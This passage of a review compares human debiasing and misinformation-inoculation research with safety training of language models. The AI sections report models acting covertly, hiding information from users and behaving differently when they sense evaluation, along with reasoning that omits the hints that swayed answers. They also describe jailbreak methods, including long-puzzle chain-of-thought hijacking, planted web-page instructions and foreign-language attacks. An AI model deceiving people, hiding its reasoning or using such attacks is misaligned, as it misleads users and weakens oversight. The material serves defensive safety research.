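These tests made transfer easy because they came straight after the lesson and the instructions told trained participants that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. Fong and colleagues removed both aids in another experiment. They telephoned 193 men from a university statistics course, half in the first week and half in the last, and presented the call as a survey about sport. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the following season. The statistical explanation is that an exceptional first year is partly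 luck, so the next one will probably be closer to average. The share of students who gave a statistical explanation rose from 16% in the first week to 37% in the last, and the share of all students who gave a good one rose from about 2% to 14%. On a question about batting averages, statistical answers rose from 50% to 70%, but two other questions showed no improvement.

Fong and Nisbett tested the effect of a delay in *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning* (1991). They taught people a statistical rule with examples from either sport or ability testing, then tested them on both subjects. In an immediate test, people did equally well on both. After two weeks, they did worse on the subject they hadn't studied, but still better than people with no training.

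Training can produce a statistically significant improvement and still leave most people making the same mistake. Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, replied that most of the trained college students in this research still did not apply the rule to the problems. Much longer training may work better. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, found large improvements in reasoning about everyday events among graduate students of psychology and medicine, whose courses involve years of practice with uncertain evidence.

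### Asking a model whether it could be wrong

Hills adapted "consider the opposite" for language models by having the user ask, "Could you be wrong?" after the model answers. In one demonstration, ChatGPT-4o was asked to match words with the names Sara and John, and it gave Sara all the words about home and family and John all the words about work. After the question, it replied that its answer had followed gender stereotypes and offered to revise it. In another, it chose an answer to a medical question about an organ that doesn't exist. When asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that the disease in the question seemed to be fictional. Hills repeated each demonstration more than ten times with similar results, and got comparable results with models from three other companies.

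The model evidently had knowledge that it hadn't used in its first answer. But Hills asked the question only after wrong or incomplete answers, and a model might also give up complete and correct ones. In a similar test, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues doubted every answer and asked whether the model was sure, and the accuracy of an untrained Llama model fell by 33 points. To measure the benefit of Hills's question, a developer would have to count both the wrong answers the model corrects and the right answers it abandons. Someone who wants to manipulate a model can also ask whether it could be wrong.

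*Prompting Techniques for Reducing Social Bias in LLMs* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of 18 prompts on a different problem. Five models filled in blanks in sentences about social groups. Telling the model to act as a person who thinks slowly and step by step reduced stereotyped answers by about 5% on average. Telling it to act as a person who always avoids bias and stereotypes reduced them by about 7%, and adding slow, step-by-step thinking to that prompt did not reduce them further.

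Lord and colleagues had found the reverse in people, who gained more from a procedure than from an appeal to be fair. The two studies aren't equivalent, because "consider the opposite" says what to think about and "think slowly" doesn't. A direct instruction to be fair also suits the task in the model study, since a model can follow it by choosing a less stereotyped word. In a factual dispute with a user, no answer is obviously the fair one.

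### Deliberative alignment

A developer can also train a procedure into the model. In ordinary safety fine-tuning, the model sees which requests to refuse but has to infer the rule behind the refusals. Deliberative alignment teaches it the text of the rules and how to reason from them. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) and used it on the company's o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It works as follows:

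1. The developer takes a model that can reason but has had no safety training, and gives it a request together with the relevant part of the safety policy.
2. The model reasons about how the policy applies, and then answers.
3. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the developer keeps the best.
4. The developer deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. The model now has to recall the policy by itself.
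5. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the second model scores new answers against the policy. It doesn't see the reasoning, because rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach the model to hide its real reasons.

Teaching a model a reasoning procedure resembles the training that worked best for Fong and colleagues, which combined an explicit rule with worked examples. The amount of practice differs, since their participants practiced for 25 minutes and a model trains on a very large number of examples.

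Guan and colleagues reported that the method made models more resistant to jailbreaks and reduced over-refusal, so the improvement didn't come only from greater suspicion. To test transfer, they trained one version without requests in foreign languages or in code. It handled such requests about as well as a version trained on them. This is good evidence that a model can recognise a familiar kind of request in an unfamiliar form, but weaker evidence about new subjects, because the same policy covered the requests in training and in the test.

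In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues later tested models on situations further from the training examples. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a short set of principles against acting covertly, such as by secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

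Some of that improvement may depend on the models noticing that they were being tested. Their reasoning often mentioned this possibility, and the researchers found that models behaved covertly less often when they thought they were being evaluated. Fong and colleagues worried about the same thing in people, so they disguised their last test as a sports survey. The experiment on models also measured what they do on their own initiative, so a model that has stopped hiding things from users could still give in to a persistent user.

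### Does longer reasoning help?

If a model has learned a procedure, giving it more time to reason should help it apply the procedure. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They attacked the models in several ways, including with instructions planted in web pages, and varied how much computation the models spent on reasoning. For many of the attacks, the success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased, even though the models had not been trained on those attacks.

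More reasoning helped less when the safety policy was unclear about whether a request was acceptable, because a model can't settle an ambiguous rule by thinking longer. Some attacks also targeted the reasoning directly, by getting the model to think less or to use its reasoning on something useless.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that long reasoning can even make an attack easier. The researchers surrounded harmful requests with long, harmless puzzles, so that the model reasoned at length about something else. The attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on each of four reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers argue that the long puzzle weakens the internal signal that normally leads to a refusal. Newer models may resist this attack, but the length of a model's reasoning is still a poor measure of how carefully it has considered the request.

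Reasoning can also justify an answer that the model reached for another reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

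People who argue for a conclusion they have already reached may feel more certain of it afterwards. A model's written reasoning can similarly make readers more certain of a manipulated answer, because a detailed argument for the answer looks like independent support. Developers should therefore compare the model's answers with and without the manipulation rather than rely on the reasoning to reveal it.

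Reasoning has helped less against ordinary persuasion, which still worked on the reasoning models that Meincke and colleagues tested. More reasoning seems to help most when the model has a clear rule and the attack plainly violates it, as when a web page contains an instruction unrelated to the user's task. It helps less when the pressure looks like a normal part of the conversation.

### Recognising when a rule applies

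Someone can fail to use a rule because they don't notice that it applies, or because they apply it badly. To separate these failures, Fong and colleagues asked people to explain why a traveller who has an excellent first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed on returning. In one version, the traveller can't read the menu and picks a dish by dropping a pencil on it, which makes the role of luck obvious. Among students with no statistical training, this detail raised the share of statistical explanations from 5% to 50%. But only about 10% of their statistical explanations were good, compared with almost 80% among research scientists. The hint helped people notice that chance mattered, but they still needed training to explain how.

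Models can also fail either to recognise that a rule covers a request or to apply the rule correctly. A model that refuses a plain request but complies when the same request follows a long puzzle has probably learned the rule and failed to recognise that it still applies. If a model discusses the right part of its policy but reaches the wrong conclusion, the failure is in applying the rule. The good results on foreign languages and coded text suggest that training can prevent many recognition failures when only the form of the request changes. Social pressure is likely to make recognition harder, because a user who insists may or may not have a good reason.

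A developer can find out which failure is more common by adding a hint to the prompts. Suppose a model gives in to 40 out of 100 held-out attacks. The developer runs them again with a sentence that points out which rule is relevant, without saying what the answer should be. If the model now gives in to only 10, it had probably failed to recognize that the rule applied in about 30 of the attacks. The developer should also add the sentence to 100 legitimate prompts that look similar. If the model starts refusing those too, the sentence has made it more likely to refuse in general, and the drop from 40 to 10 isn't reliable evidence of better recognition.

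If the model fails to recognize when the rule applies, a longer or more detailed policy will help little, and the model needs practice at spotting relevant cases among many that only look relevant. If the model applies the rule badly, the developer should first check whether the policy gives a clear answer. Where it doesn't, the training examples need to show how to weigh the competing considerations.

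## Practice with feedback: what lasted and transferred in people

People who have learned a rule still have to notice when it applies, and most teachers would try to build that skill through practice with feedback. Researchers judge the results by immediate improvement, retention (how much of the effect remains after a delay) and transfer. Near transfer is improvement on tasks like those in the training, and far transfer is improvement on tasks that differ in form, subject and setting. Far transfer matters most for resisting manipulation, because the target doesn't choose what form the manipulation takes.

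### The average effect of training

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, collected 54 randomised trials of debiasing in education, with 10,941 participants. They could pool the results of 41 studies, and found an average improvement of *g* = 0.26. This statistic, Hedges' *g*, expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

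$$g = J \cdot \frac{M_T - M_C}{s}$$

*M*ₜ and *M*꜀ are the average scores of the trained and untrained groups, with higher scores meaning less bias. *s* is their pooled standard deviation, and *J* is a correction factor slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples.

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.26 means that the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students. If half of the untrained students got a question wrong, about 40% of the trained ones would still get it wrong. The 95% confidence interval for *g* runs from 0.14 to 0.39, which corresponds to 44% to 35% of trained students getting that question wrong.

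The true effect may be smaller. Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every study had an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that weaknesses in its design or reporting could have distorted the result. They also saw some risk that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished. The evidence mostly concerns the tasks that the training targeted, and it remains unclear whether students make better decisions outside the classroom.

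In the University of Queensland news release *Change my mind* (2025), review co-author Michael Noetel said that hands-on practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain bias. The review's abstract is more cautious and calls for more research into which teaching methods work best. Experiments that compare methods directly are a better guide.

Few researchers have checked whether the effects last. For their 2021 review, Korteling and colleagues looked for studies that measured bias at least two weeks after training, or that tested far transfer by testing trained people without their knowledge in a different and realistic setting. They screened 52 articles and kept the 12 mentioned earlier. All 12 measured retention, but only one tested far transfer. Six of the rejected articles tested only near transfer, for instance with another set of similar questions.

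Eleven of the 12 studies used games or videos, most covered the same few biases, and none followed people for longer than 12 weeks. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

### The game "Missing"

Some of the best results in that review came from Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*. IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, paid for the work and chose six biases that affect intelligence analysts. The first game, "Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes", covers three of them: confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the fundamental attribution error, which is the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character and overlook their situation. This is the missing-neighbour game mentioned earlier. Each of the three levels works as follows:

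1. The player makes choices that invite bias, such as deciding which evidence to look for. Eight choices in the game invite confirmation bias.
2. Experts define the three biases, suggest ways to avoid them and describe real cases, such as analysts' conclusion before the Iraq War that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.
3. The player learns how biased each of their own choices was, and how they could have avoided the bias.
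4. The player solves new practice problems and gets immediate feedback on each.

The practice problems teach the player, in several settings, to look for evidence that could prove an idea wrong. In one, a cake made with honey, margarine and brown flour has turned out well, and the player has to test whether the honey was the reason. The right test is to bake it again with sugar instead of honey and keep everything else the same. In another, the player has to find out whether someone is an extravert, and learns to ask questions that could show the person is an introvert.

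Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to play the game or watch a 30-minute video. The video defined the same biases, showed actors committing them and suggested remedies, but offered no practice or personal feedback. In the first experiment, 196 of the 243 participants took another test eight weeks later. A second experiment, with 238 participants and a follow-up after 12 weeks, used a different game and video about anchoring, representativeness and social projection (assuming that other people think and feel as you do). The table shows how far average bias scores fell from their level before training.

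| Training | Fall immediately afterwards | Fall at the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% |
| First video | 19% | 20% |
| Second game | 32% | 24% |
| Second video | 26% | 19% |

The games reduced bias more than the videos did at both times, though the difference at 12 weeks in the second experiment was not quite statistically significant. The videos taught people more about the biases. On a test of recognising the first three biases and telling them apart, average scores rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 after the video and from 36 to 59 after the game.

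These falls are not comparable with the *g* of 0.26, which compares trained students with untrained ones, because Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group. People may improve just by taking a test more than once. Korteling and colleagues describe a study by Rhodes and others in which people who watched an unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later, although they improved less than those who had played a game. The first game also took about twice as long as the video, so the extra time may explain some of its advantage. Several of the researchers had helped make the game, but independent analysts confirmed the results.

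Other comparisons are less favourable to games. Rhodes and colleagues tested five games, and in their second experiment the best three no longer had any advantage over a related video after 12 weeks. In a study by Lee and colleagues, a game on its own did no better than a slideshow lecture. Only people who received both kept their full improvement after four weeks, which suggests that practice works best when combined with an explanation.

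The first game also produced evidence of near transfer. It taught people to avoid three forms of confirmation bias, and the test included three others. Immediately after the game, people had improved about equally on both sets, by 0.78 and 0.79 standard deviations. After eight weeks, they were still 0.24 standard deviations better on the forms they had practised and 0.65 better on the others. Morewedge and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two sets once they allowed for earlier scores.

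It is unclear whether all three of the other forms were new to the players. Morewedge and colleagues count a 1968 task by the psychologist Peter Wason as one of the three, but a later paper on the same game lists that task among the exercises. All of these tests were also questionnaires that people knew were part of a study.

### A test in disguise

The later paper, the field study by Sellier and colleagues, was the only one in the review that tested far transfer. Sceptics such as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had suggested that training might teach people to correct biases when reminded, but wouldn't help in everyday life, where reminders are absent. Sellier and colleagues therefore measured a decision that students had no reason to connect with the game.

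HEC Paris, a business school, offered "Missing" to 318 graduate students as free training that could improve their managerial decisions. All but two volunteered, and each chose a session within a 20-day period. In one of their regular courses, the students also had to solve a business case that was not on the syllabus. Different staff ran the course and the training, and nobody told the students that the two were connected until the study was over.

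Each student played the head of a motor-racing team deciding whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing would be expensive, and the story and the possible winnings favoured racing as long as the engine was unlikely to fail. One graph showed past engine failures at different temperatures but seemed inconclusive on its own. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, showed the races without a failure. Only students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold weather.

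The case is based on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Sellier and colleagues changed its name and details so that students couldn't find the solution online. The case tests for confirmation bias because someone who already favours racing can look at the first graph, find nothing decisive against racing and stop looking.

Sellier and colleagues used the training schedule as a substitute for random assignment. Some students had booked a session before the class that used the case, and others had booked one after it. The researchers excluded 26 students who weren't certain the case was new to them, which left 182 trained students and 108 untrained ones, including 22 who had booked a later session and then missed it.

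Among untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of trained students, a difference of 13.4 percentage points with a margin of error of about 11 points. Trained students were therefore about 19% less likely to make the worse choice. Sellier and colleagues' original abstract gave this figure as 29%, which doesn't match the results. The abstract now on the journal's website gives 19%.

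Korteling and colleagues also misread the 19% as the share of students in whom the training transferred. The training changed the decisions of about 13 in every 100 students, assuming it never led anyone to race who would otherwise have withdrawn. Most trained students still made the worse choice.

The researchers report that the effect lasted, but the evidence for this is weaker. Of the 125 students who had played up to 11 days before the case, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of the 57 who had played 43 to 52 days before it. The difference between these groups could easily be due to chance, but so could the 9-point difference between the second group and the untrained students.

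Students chose their own sessions, so better decision-makers may have signed up earlier. Sellier and colleagues found that the effect remained when they adjusted for grades, work experience and scores on a short test of reflective thinking. It also remained among students who had played just before or just after the case, who probably differed less from each other. In the narrowest comparison, of 50 students who played within a day of the case, 50.0% of trained students chose to race, compared with 85.7% of untrained students. These checks make a selection effect less likely, though the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

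The students' written reasons give some idea of what changed. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07, but not reliably more arguments against it. This is a little surprising, because the game teaches people to look for evidence against an idea. However, students may have written their reasons to justify a decision they had already made.

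Trained students might just have become more cautious. They were less confident in their decisions, although adjusting for confidence barely changed the effect of training. A second case that looked similar but had data favouring racing would have been a stronger check. Without one, we can't tell whether training improved students' judgement or just made them more willing to withdraw. Tests that use only false headlines have the same problem, since they can't distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion.

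Another objection, from Korteling and colleagues, is that the students may have learned a "trick", a rule for testing hypotheses, and still have the general tendency to favour what they already believe. This is plausible, but students who practised the rule on cakes and personalities still transferred it a long way when they used it unprompted on racing engines. If the objection is right, the benefit would be limited to problems where that rule helps.

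### Training by analogy

The variety of problems in "Missing" might help players see what the problems have in common. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) built a course around this idea in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* People often remember the surface details of an example, such as its business setting, and overlook its structure. Comparing two examples with different surface details should make their shared structure easier to notice. In earlier research they describe, management students who compared cases about bargaining were nearly three times as likely to use the principle the cases illustrated in a real negotiation as students who only read the cases.

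If the topic were sunk costs, for example, students might read about a company that keeps funding a failing product and about someone who sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. In the course, small groups worked out what such stories had in common before the trainer explained the bias. The students then thought of similar situations in their own lives, suggested ways to avoid the bias and planned how to use them.

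Aczel and colleagues assigned 154 Hungarian university students to three groups. The first group learned about six biases by analogy and four through an ordinary presentation with examples and advice. The second learned about the same six through the presentation and the other four by analogy, and the third had no training. The course took about three hours. Everyone answered a questionnaire before the course and a different version four weeks after it.

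Training by analogy produced a lasting improvement only on a group of four statistical errors, such as trusting small samples too much. On these, the students did better than those with no training, but not significantly better than those who had seen the presentation. There was no clear improvement on framing, anchoring, sunk costs, overconfidence or outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out. (The questionnaire could not measure the tenth bias, underestimating how long a task will take.)

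The questionnaire had only one question per bias, and each trained group had 50 students, so the study could have missed moderate effects. But training by analogy had no clear advantage on most biases, even though it took about twice as long as the presentation and involved much more activity. Aczel and colleagues suggest that it works best when people lack the right concept, as many do with statistics. It may help less when people know the principle but follow their first impression anyway.

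### Longer courses and training at work

Two studies published since the 2021 review address some of its criticisms. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) followed students through a semester of practice and tested them again 16 months later. The class taught five rules, including "don't infer a cause from a correlation alone" and "ignore costs you can't recover".

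The teacher introduces each rule with an easy case. For the rule about causes, it might be someone who eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Most students see the problem, and the teacher asks them to commit to the rule openly. For the rest of the semester, they meet cases where the rule is easier to miss, such as whether capital punishment works. These are mixed with cases that call for other rules. When students overlook a rule, the teacher reminds them of the easy case and lets them discover the contradiction themselves.

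The researchers compared 113 students in this class with 284 in other philosophy classes. Each student read short arguments and rated how much reason the facts gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). Four of the arguments in the table broke a rule and deserved a low rating. The other two were sound and at least moderately convincing, so they deserved a 4 or higher.

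| Argument | Trained, before | Trained, after | Untrained, after | Trained, 16 months later | Untrained, 16 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers a cause from a correlation | 4.34 | 2.73 | 4.65 | 3.39 | 4.98 |
| Ignores regression to the mean | 4.52 | 2.04 | 4.96 | 3.18 | 4.25 |
| Counts sunk costs | 5.37 | 1.41 | 5.55 | 1.86 | 4.17 |
| Ignores better alternatives | 5.38 | 2.24 | 5.65 | 2.32 | 4.95 |
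| Sound, about a cause | 4.21 | 3.97 | 4.24 | 3.68 | 4.17 |
| Sound, about a choice | 6.10 | 5.88 | 6.12 | 5.57 | 6.27 |

The immediate effects ranged from 0.9 to 2.0 standard deviations. Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The fifth rule concerned the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely. Students already did well on that question before the class, so they had little room to improve.

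Bishop and colleagues included the sound arguments to check whether the class only made students more sceptical in general. It seems to have made them slightly more so. Sixteen months later, trained students rated the sound argument about a cause 0.49 points lower than untrained students did, but they rated the unsound one 1.59 points lower. Most of the effect was therefore specific to bad arguments. But trained students still rated the two arguments almost equally, 3.68 and 3.39, so many of them must still have had trouble telling good causal arguments from bad ones.

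The 16-month results come from only 94 students, 28 of them trained, and those who replied may have been unusually interested. Students had also chosen their own classes. The later arguments were new, but they had the same format as the earlier ones and came from the researchers, one of whom had taught the class. Bishop said in a Florida State University announcement (2026) that the research shows the skills can produce large and lasting improvements in how people think about issues that matter in their lives. The study supports the claim about lasting improvement, but the researchers didn't observe any decisions in students' lives.

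A trial with the Chicago police did observe decisions at work. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023), the trial's public registration, describes a course that taught officers to consider interpretations of a situation beyond their first impression. The course used many exercises in different formats, intended to help officers connect its principles with their duties. According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the trial included 2,070 officers, nearly a fifth of the force. The researchers assigned training at random, tested officers four months later and examined police records.

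*A Cognitive View of Policing* (2025), the published paper, reports that trained officers used force less and made fewer discretionary arrests (those left to the officer's judgement). They were also less likely to be injured on duty. They were as active as before, so they probably weren't just avoiding work. This is strong evidence that training can change behaviour in the field. It is less clear evidence of far transfer than the racing case, because the course was designed around the situations in which the researchers measured its effects.

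### Why training often fails to transfer

One explanation is that people tie what they learn to the surface features of the examples, which would explain why Fong and Nisbett's students, two weeks after the lesson, used a statistical rule less well on a subject they hadn't studied. Experts show the same pattern. Morewedge and colleagues mention that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge. Forecasters get clear, frequent feedback on the weather, but it doesn't seem to improve their confidence judgements elsewhere.

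"Missing" is a partial exception, since its effects transferred to unfamiliar problems. Its practice problems varied in subject and format. But variety alone may not be enough, because Aczel and colleagues designed their whole course to draw attention to structure and found little improvement on most biases.

People may also know a rule without realising that it applies. *Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills* (2021) describes a direct test of this. Dutch students learned to judge whether a conclusion follows logically from the facts given, regardless of whether it is believable. They watched video lessons, practised, and then received the correct answers with a worked example. The last part of the final test used the same logic in a different kind of puzzle.

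The researchers divided the students into four groups for the transfer questions. One group received no help, and the other three received hints that the lesson was relevant. One of those three also had to recall what they had learned, and another was also reminded of the written summary. The hints should have raised scores if students had only failed to see the connection, and the reminder should have raised them if students had forgotten the rules.

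Neither kind of help made a significant difference, in a laboratory experiment with 196 students or in a classroom with 104. Students improved a little on the new kind of puzzle, whatever help they had. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty was applying the rules to an unfamiliar problem, though some students also seemed to have trouble remembering them. The laboratory experiment had only about a 47% chance of detecting a small effect, so the hints may have helped slightly.

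This seems to conflict with Bishop and colleagues' view that people mainly need practice at recognising when a rule applies. Both could be right, because some rules are harder to apply than others. Anyone who remembers to ignore sunk costs can do so at once, but a student who realises that a puzzle calls for formal logic still has to work out the answer. Hints should help most when the rule is simple and people already understand it.

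A third possibility is that most courses are too short. The semester-long class had much larger effects than Aczel and colleagues' three-hour course, although the two used different tests. Korteling and colleagues report that in three of four studies with more than one session, playing a game twice reduced bias more than playing it once. According to *Easier Said Than Taught* (2026), a review of critical-thinking teaching in universities, far transfer needs both practice and teaching that helps students use their knowledge in unfamiliar contexts.

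More demanding practice has not been a reliable substitute. In *Effects of Self-explaining on Learning and Transfer of Critical Thinking Skills*, van Peppen, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2018) asked students to explain their reasoning to themselves as they practised. This had no effect on transfer and worsened performance on some of the practised tasks. In a later experiment, van Peppen and other researchers had students compare correct and incorrect solutions, which improved neither learning nor transfer. Mixing problem types and having students repeatedly recall the material have also failed to produce far transfer in this kind of research, though both methods work in other subjects.

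Some of the success in earlier studies may depend on people knowing that they are being tested. A questionnaire about bias, given right after a lesson about bias, reminds people to use what they have just learned. Without that reminder, they may do much worse even though they still remember the lesson.

The racing case shows that training can still have some effect without a reminder. The fall from 72.2% to 58.8% is equivalent to about a third of a standard deviation. After the case, most of the same students answered questionnaires about the other two biases in the game, and the trained students did better by 0.50 and 0.63 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the biases differ, but it is consistent with the idea that obvious tests overstate how much people will use their training.

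These explanations can all be true of the same course. Someone might learn a rule from too few examples, associate it with the subject of those examples, and then use it only when a questionnaire reminds them of it.

### What the successful programmes share

The game "Missing", the critical-thinking class and the police course each taught a few general ideas and had people apply them in many different situations. In the game and the class, people also made their own mistakes and learned why they were wrong, which gave them a reason to change that a definition of the bias would not. Bishop and colleagues think openly committing to a rule adds to the effect, because students who then break it have to admit the error.

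But some less successful programmes had the same features. Aczel and colleagues gave students a report on their mistakes before the course and used varied examples, and the Dutch students received feedback after they practised. The programmes may have differed in how much practice people had, how simple the rules were or how closely the test resembled the training.

Sellier and colleagues suggest that the game "Missing" may have worked because it is engaging, gives intensive practice with feedback, or covers a broad range of problems. They could not tell which of these mattered, because every trained student played the same game. Comparing the game with the video doesn't isolate the cause either, because the two differed in all three ways. To find out whether breadth matters, researchers would have to give two groups equal practice and feedback, one on a single kind of problem and the other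 on several, and then test both on a kind that neither had seen.

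## Choosing training attacks so that resistance extends to new ones

A developer training a model on attacks could use thousands of variations on a single jailbreak, or a few examples each of a hundred different ones. The research on people leaves open whether breadth matters. Experiments on models can come closer to an answer, because a developer can train copies of one model on different sets of attacks and test them all the same way.

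### Inoculating against a claim or a technique

Psychologists who inoculate people against misinformation can either refute a specific false claim, such as a rumour that a vaccine causes infertility, or teach people to recognise a technique, such as scapegoating, that can appear in a message about anything. There are far fewer techniques than false claims, so teaching techniques looks like the better choice if people can apply what they learn.

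Early inoculation studies gave mixed results on whether refuting some arguments also protects people against others, but the research as a whole suggests that it does. Protection can also spread to related topics. Parker, Ivanov and Compton (2012), in *Inoculation’s efficacy with young adults’ risky behaviors*, found that inoculating young adults against pressure to have unprotected sex also protected their attitudes to binge drinking, which the inoculation had not addressed. In *Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation* (2016), 118 people read a message about one topic and then faced attacks on their attitudes to three related ones. The message protected two of the three, apparently because it led people to argue back more. Both studies were small, and people who habitually argue back would presumably resist good arguments too.

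The most direct evidence on techniques comes from *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022). In its first experiment, 1,216 people rated the reliability of nine social media posts before and after playing Bad News. Six posts were real misinformation, each using one of the game's six techniques. A seventh was a false post about the coronavirus, and the other two were genuine news. The average rating of the seven misleading posts fell from 2.58 to 2.22 on a 7-point scale, an effect of 0.37 standard deviations. This result is typical. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies and found an average fall of 0.36 in the credibility of misinformation.

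For the second experiment, with 968 players, Roozenbeek and colleagues chose false headlines that used none of the techniques in the game. Belief in them fell by only 0.10 standard deviations, and belief in real headlines did not change on average. Taken at face value, roughly a quarter of the protection carried over to misinformation that players had not learned to recognise.

That fraction is very uncertain. The first experiment asked how reliable posts were, the second asked how accurate headlines were, and neither had a control group. The second experiment used two sets of headlines, and half of the players saw the sets in reverse order. For one set, players who had finished the game rated the false headlines as less accurate (2.41 on average) than players who had not started it (2.66). For the other set, there was no difference. Roozenbeek and colleagues point out that nobody had yet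 taught people one technique, such as conspiracy theories, and tested them on a completely different one, such as impersonation.

Another gap lies between recognising a technique on request and noticing it unprompted. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* notes that there is plenty of evidence that inoculation helps people recognise techniques on request, but much less that it helps them notice techniques unprompted. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) report more encouraging results in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*. They showed 2,430 people in the UK real misinformation in a simulated feed and measured how often participants engaged with it. Inoculation reduced engagement more than labelling posts as false did.

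Similarly, a developer can expect a model to resist the techniques in its training set well and other techniques less well. The size of the gap depends on what the model has learned to recognise.

### Mismatched generalisation

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work on models that have had safety training. One is that a prompt can make the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to be safe. The other is mismatched generalisation, which means that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model understands. A model learns many languages and formats from its original training text, but the examples used for safety training were mostly in plain English. The model could therefore understand and answer a harmful request in an unusual format that its safety training didn't cover.

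Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built a small artificial language to study how this happens. Each input combined a task with something to perform it on, because a request's safety depends on both. Designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle and describing the history of bombs are fine. The researchers gave some tasks two names with the same meaning and used only one of them in safety training. The other name represented a foreign language.

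Jain and colleagues found that safety training changed the model's parameters very little. The change acted mainly on inputs that the model represented as unsafe, and it separated the model's internal activity on those inputs from its activity on safe ones. Jailbreaks produced activity more like that of safe inputs, so the change had little effect on them. Where they could, the researchers ran similar experiments on Llama models, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions in ordinary language.

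Developers have since narrowed the gap. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, for instance, worked on requests in foreign languages and in code even when the training set contained none. But the gap remains for some models. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of the attacks that still worked on a specially hardened 8-billion-parameter Llama model pushed it into another language or a colloquial dialect of English.

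Resistance doesn't always improve from one model to the next. OpenAI disclosed in the highlights of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the safety tests of two new models, that it had seen jailbreak resistance get worse and had adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes this and adds that the adjustment solved only part of the problem. The highlights don't give a cause, so this may not be a case of mismatched generalisation. Still, whenever a model learns to understand new kinds of input, its developer has more to cover in safety training.

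### More examples of the same attacks

If the problem is narrow coverage, a more varied training set is the obvious remedy. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* with a data set called Egida. They gathered 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public collections, sorted them into 27 subjects, and combined each request with about 20 styles of jailbreak.

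They then divided the material so that training and testing shared no subjects and no attack styles. The training half covered subjects such as cybercrime and hate speech, and the test half covered health, non-violent crime, and illegal weapons and substances. The test half also contained the styles that had worked best on the original models. For each of four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they found the training prompts that the model answered unsafely. They paired each unsafe answer with a safe one from another model and used preference optimisation to train the model to favour the safe one.

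The trained models let through 10% to 30% fewer of the unseen attacks. For three of the four models, most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 examples, and training cost between $3 and $20. Model family mattered more than size. After 1,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested whether variety mattered by training models on one, two, four or six groups of topics, and on one, two, four, eight or twelve attack styles. More variety helped in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of examples had a stronger effect. They concluded that variety is useful but not fundamental.

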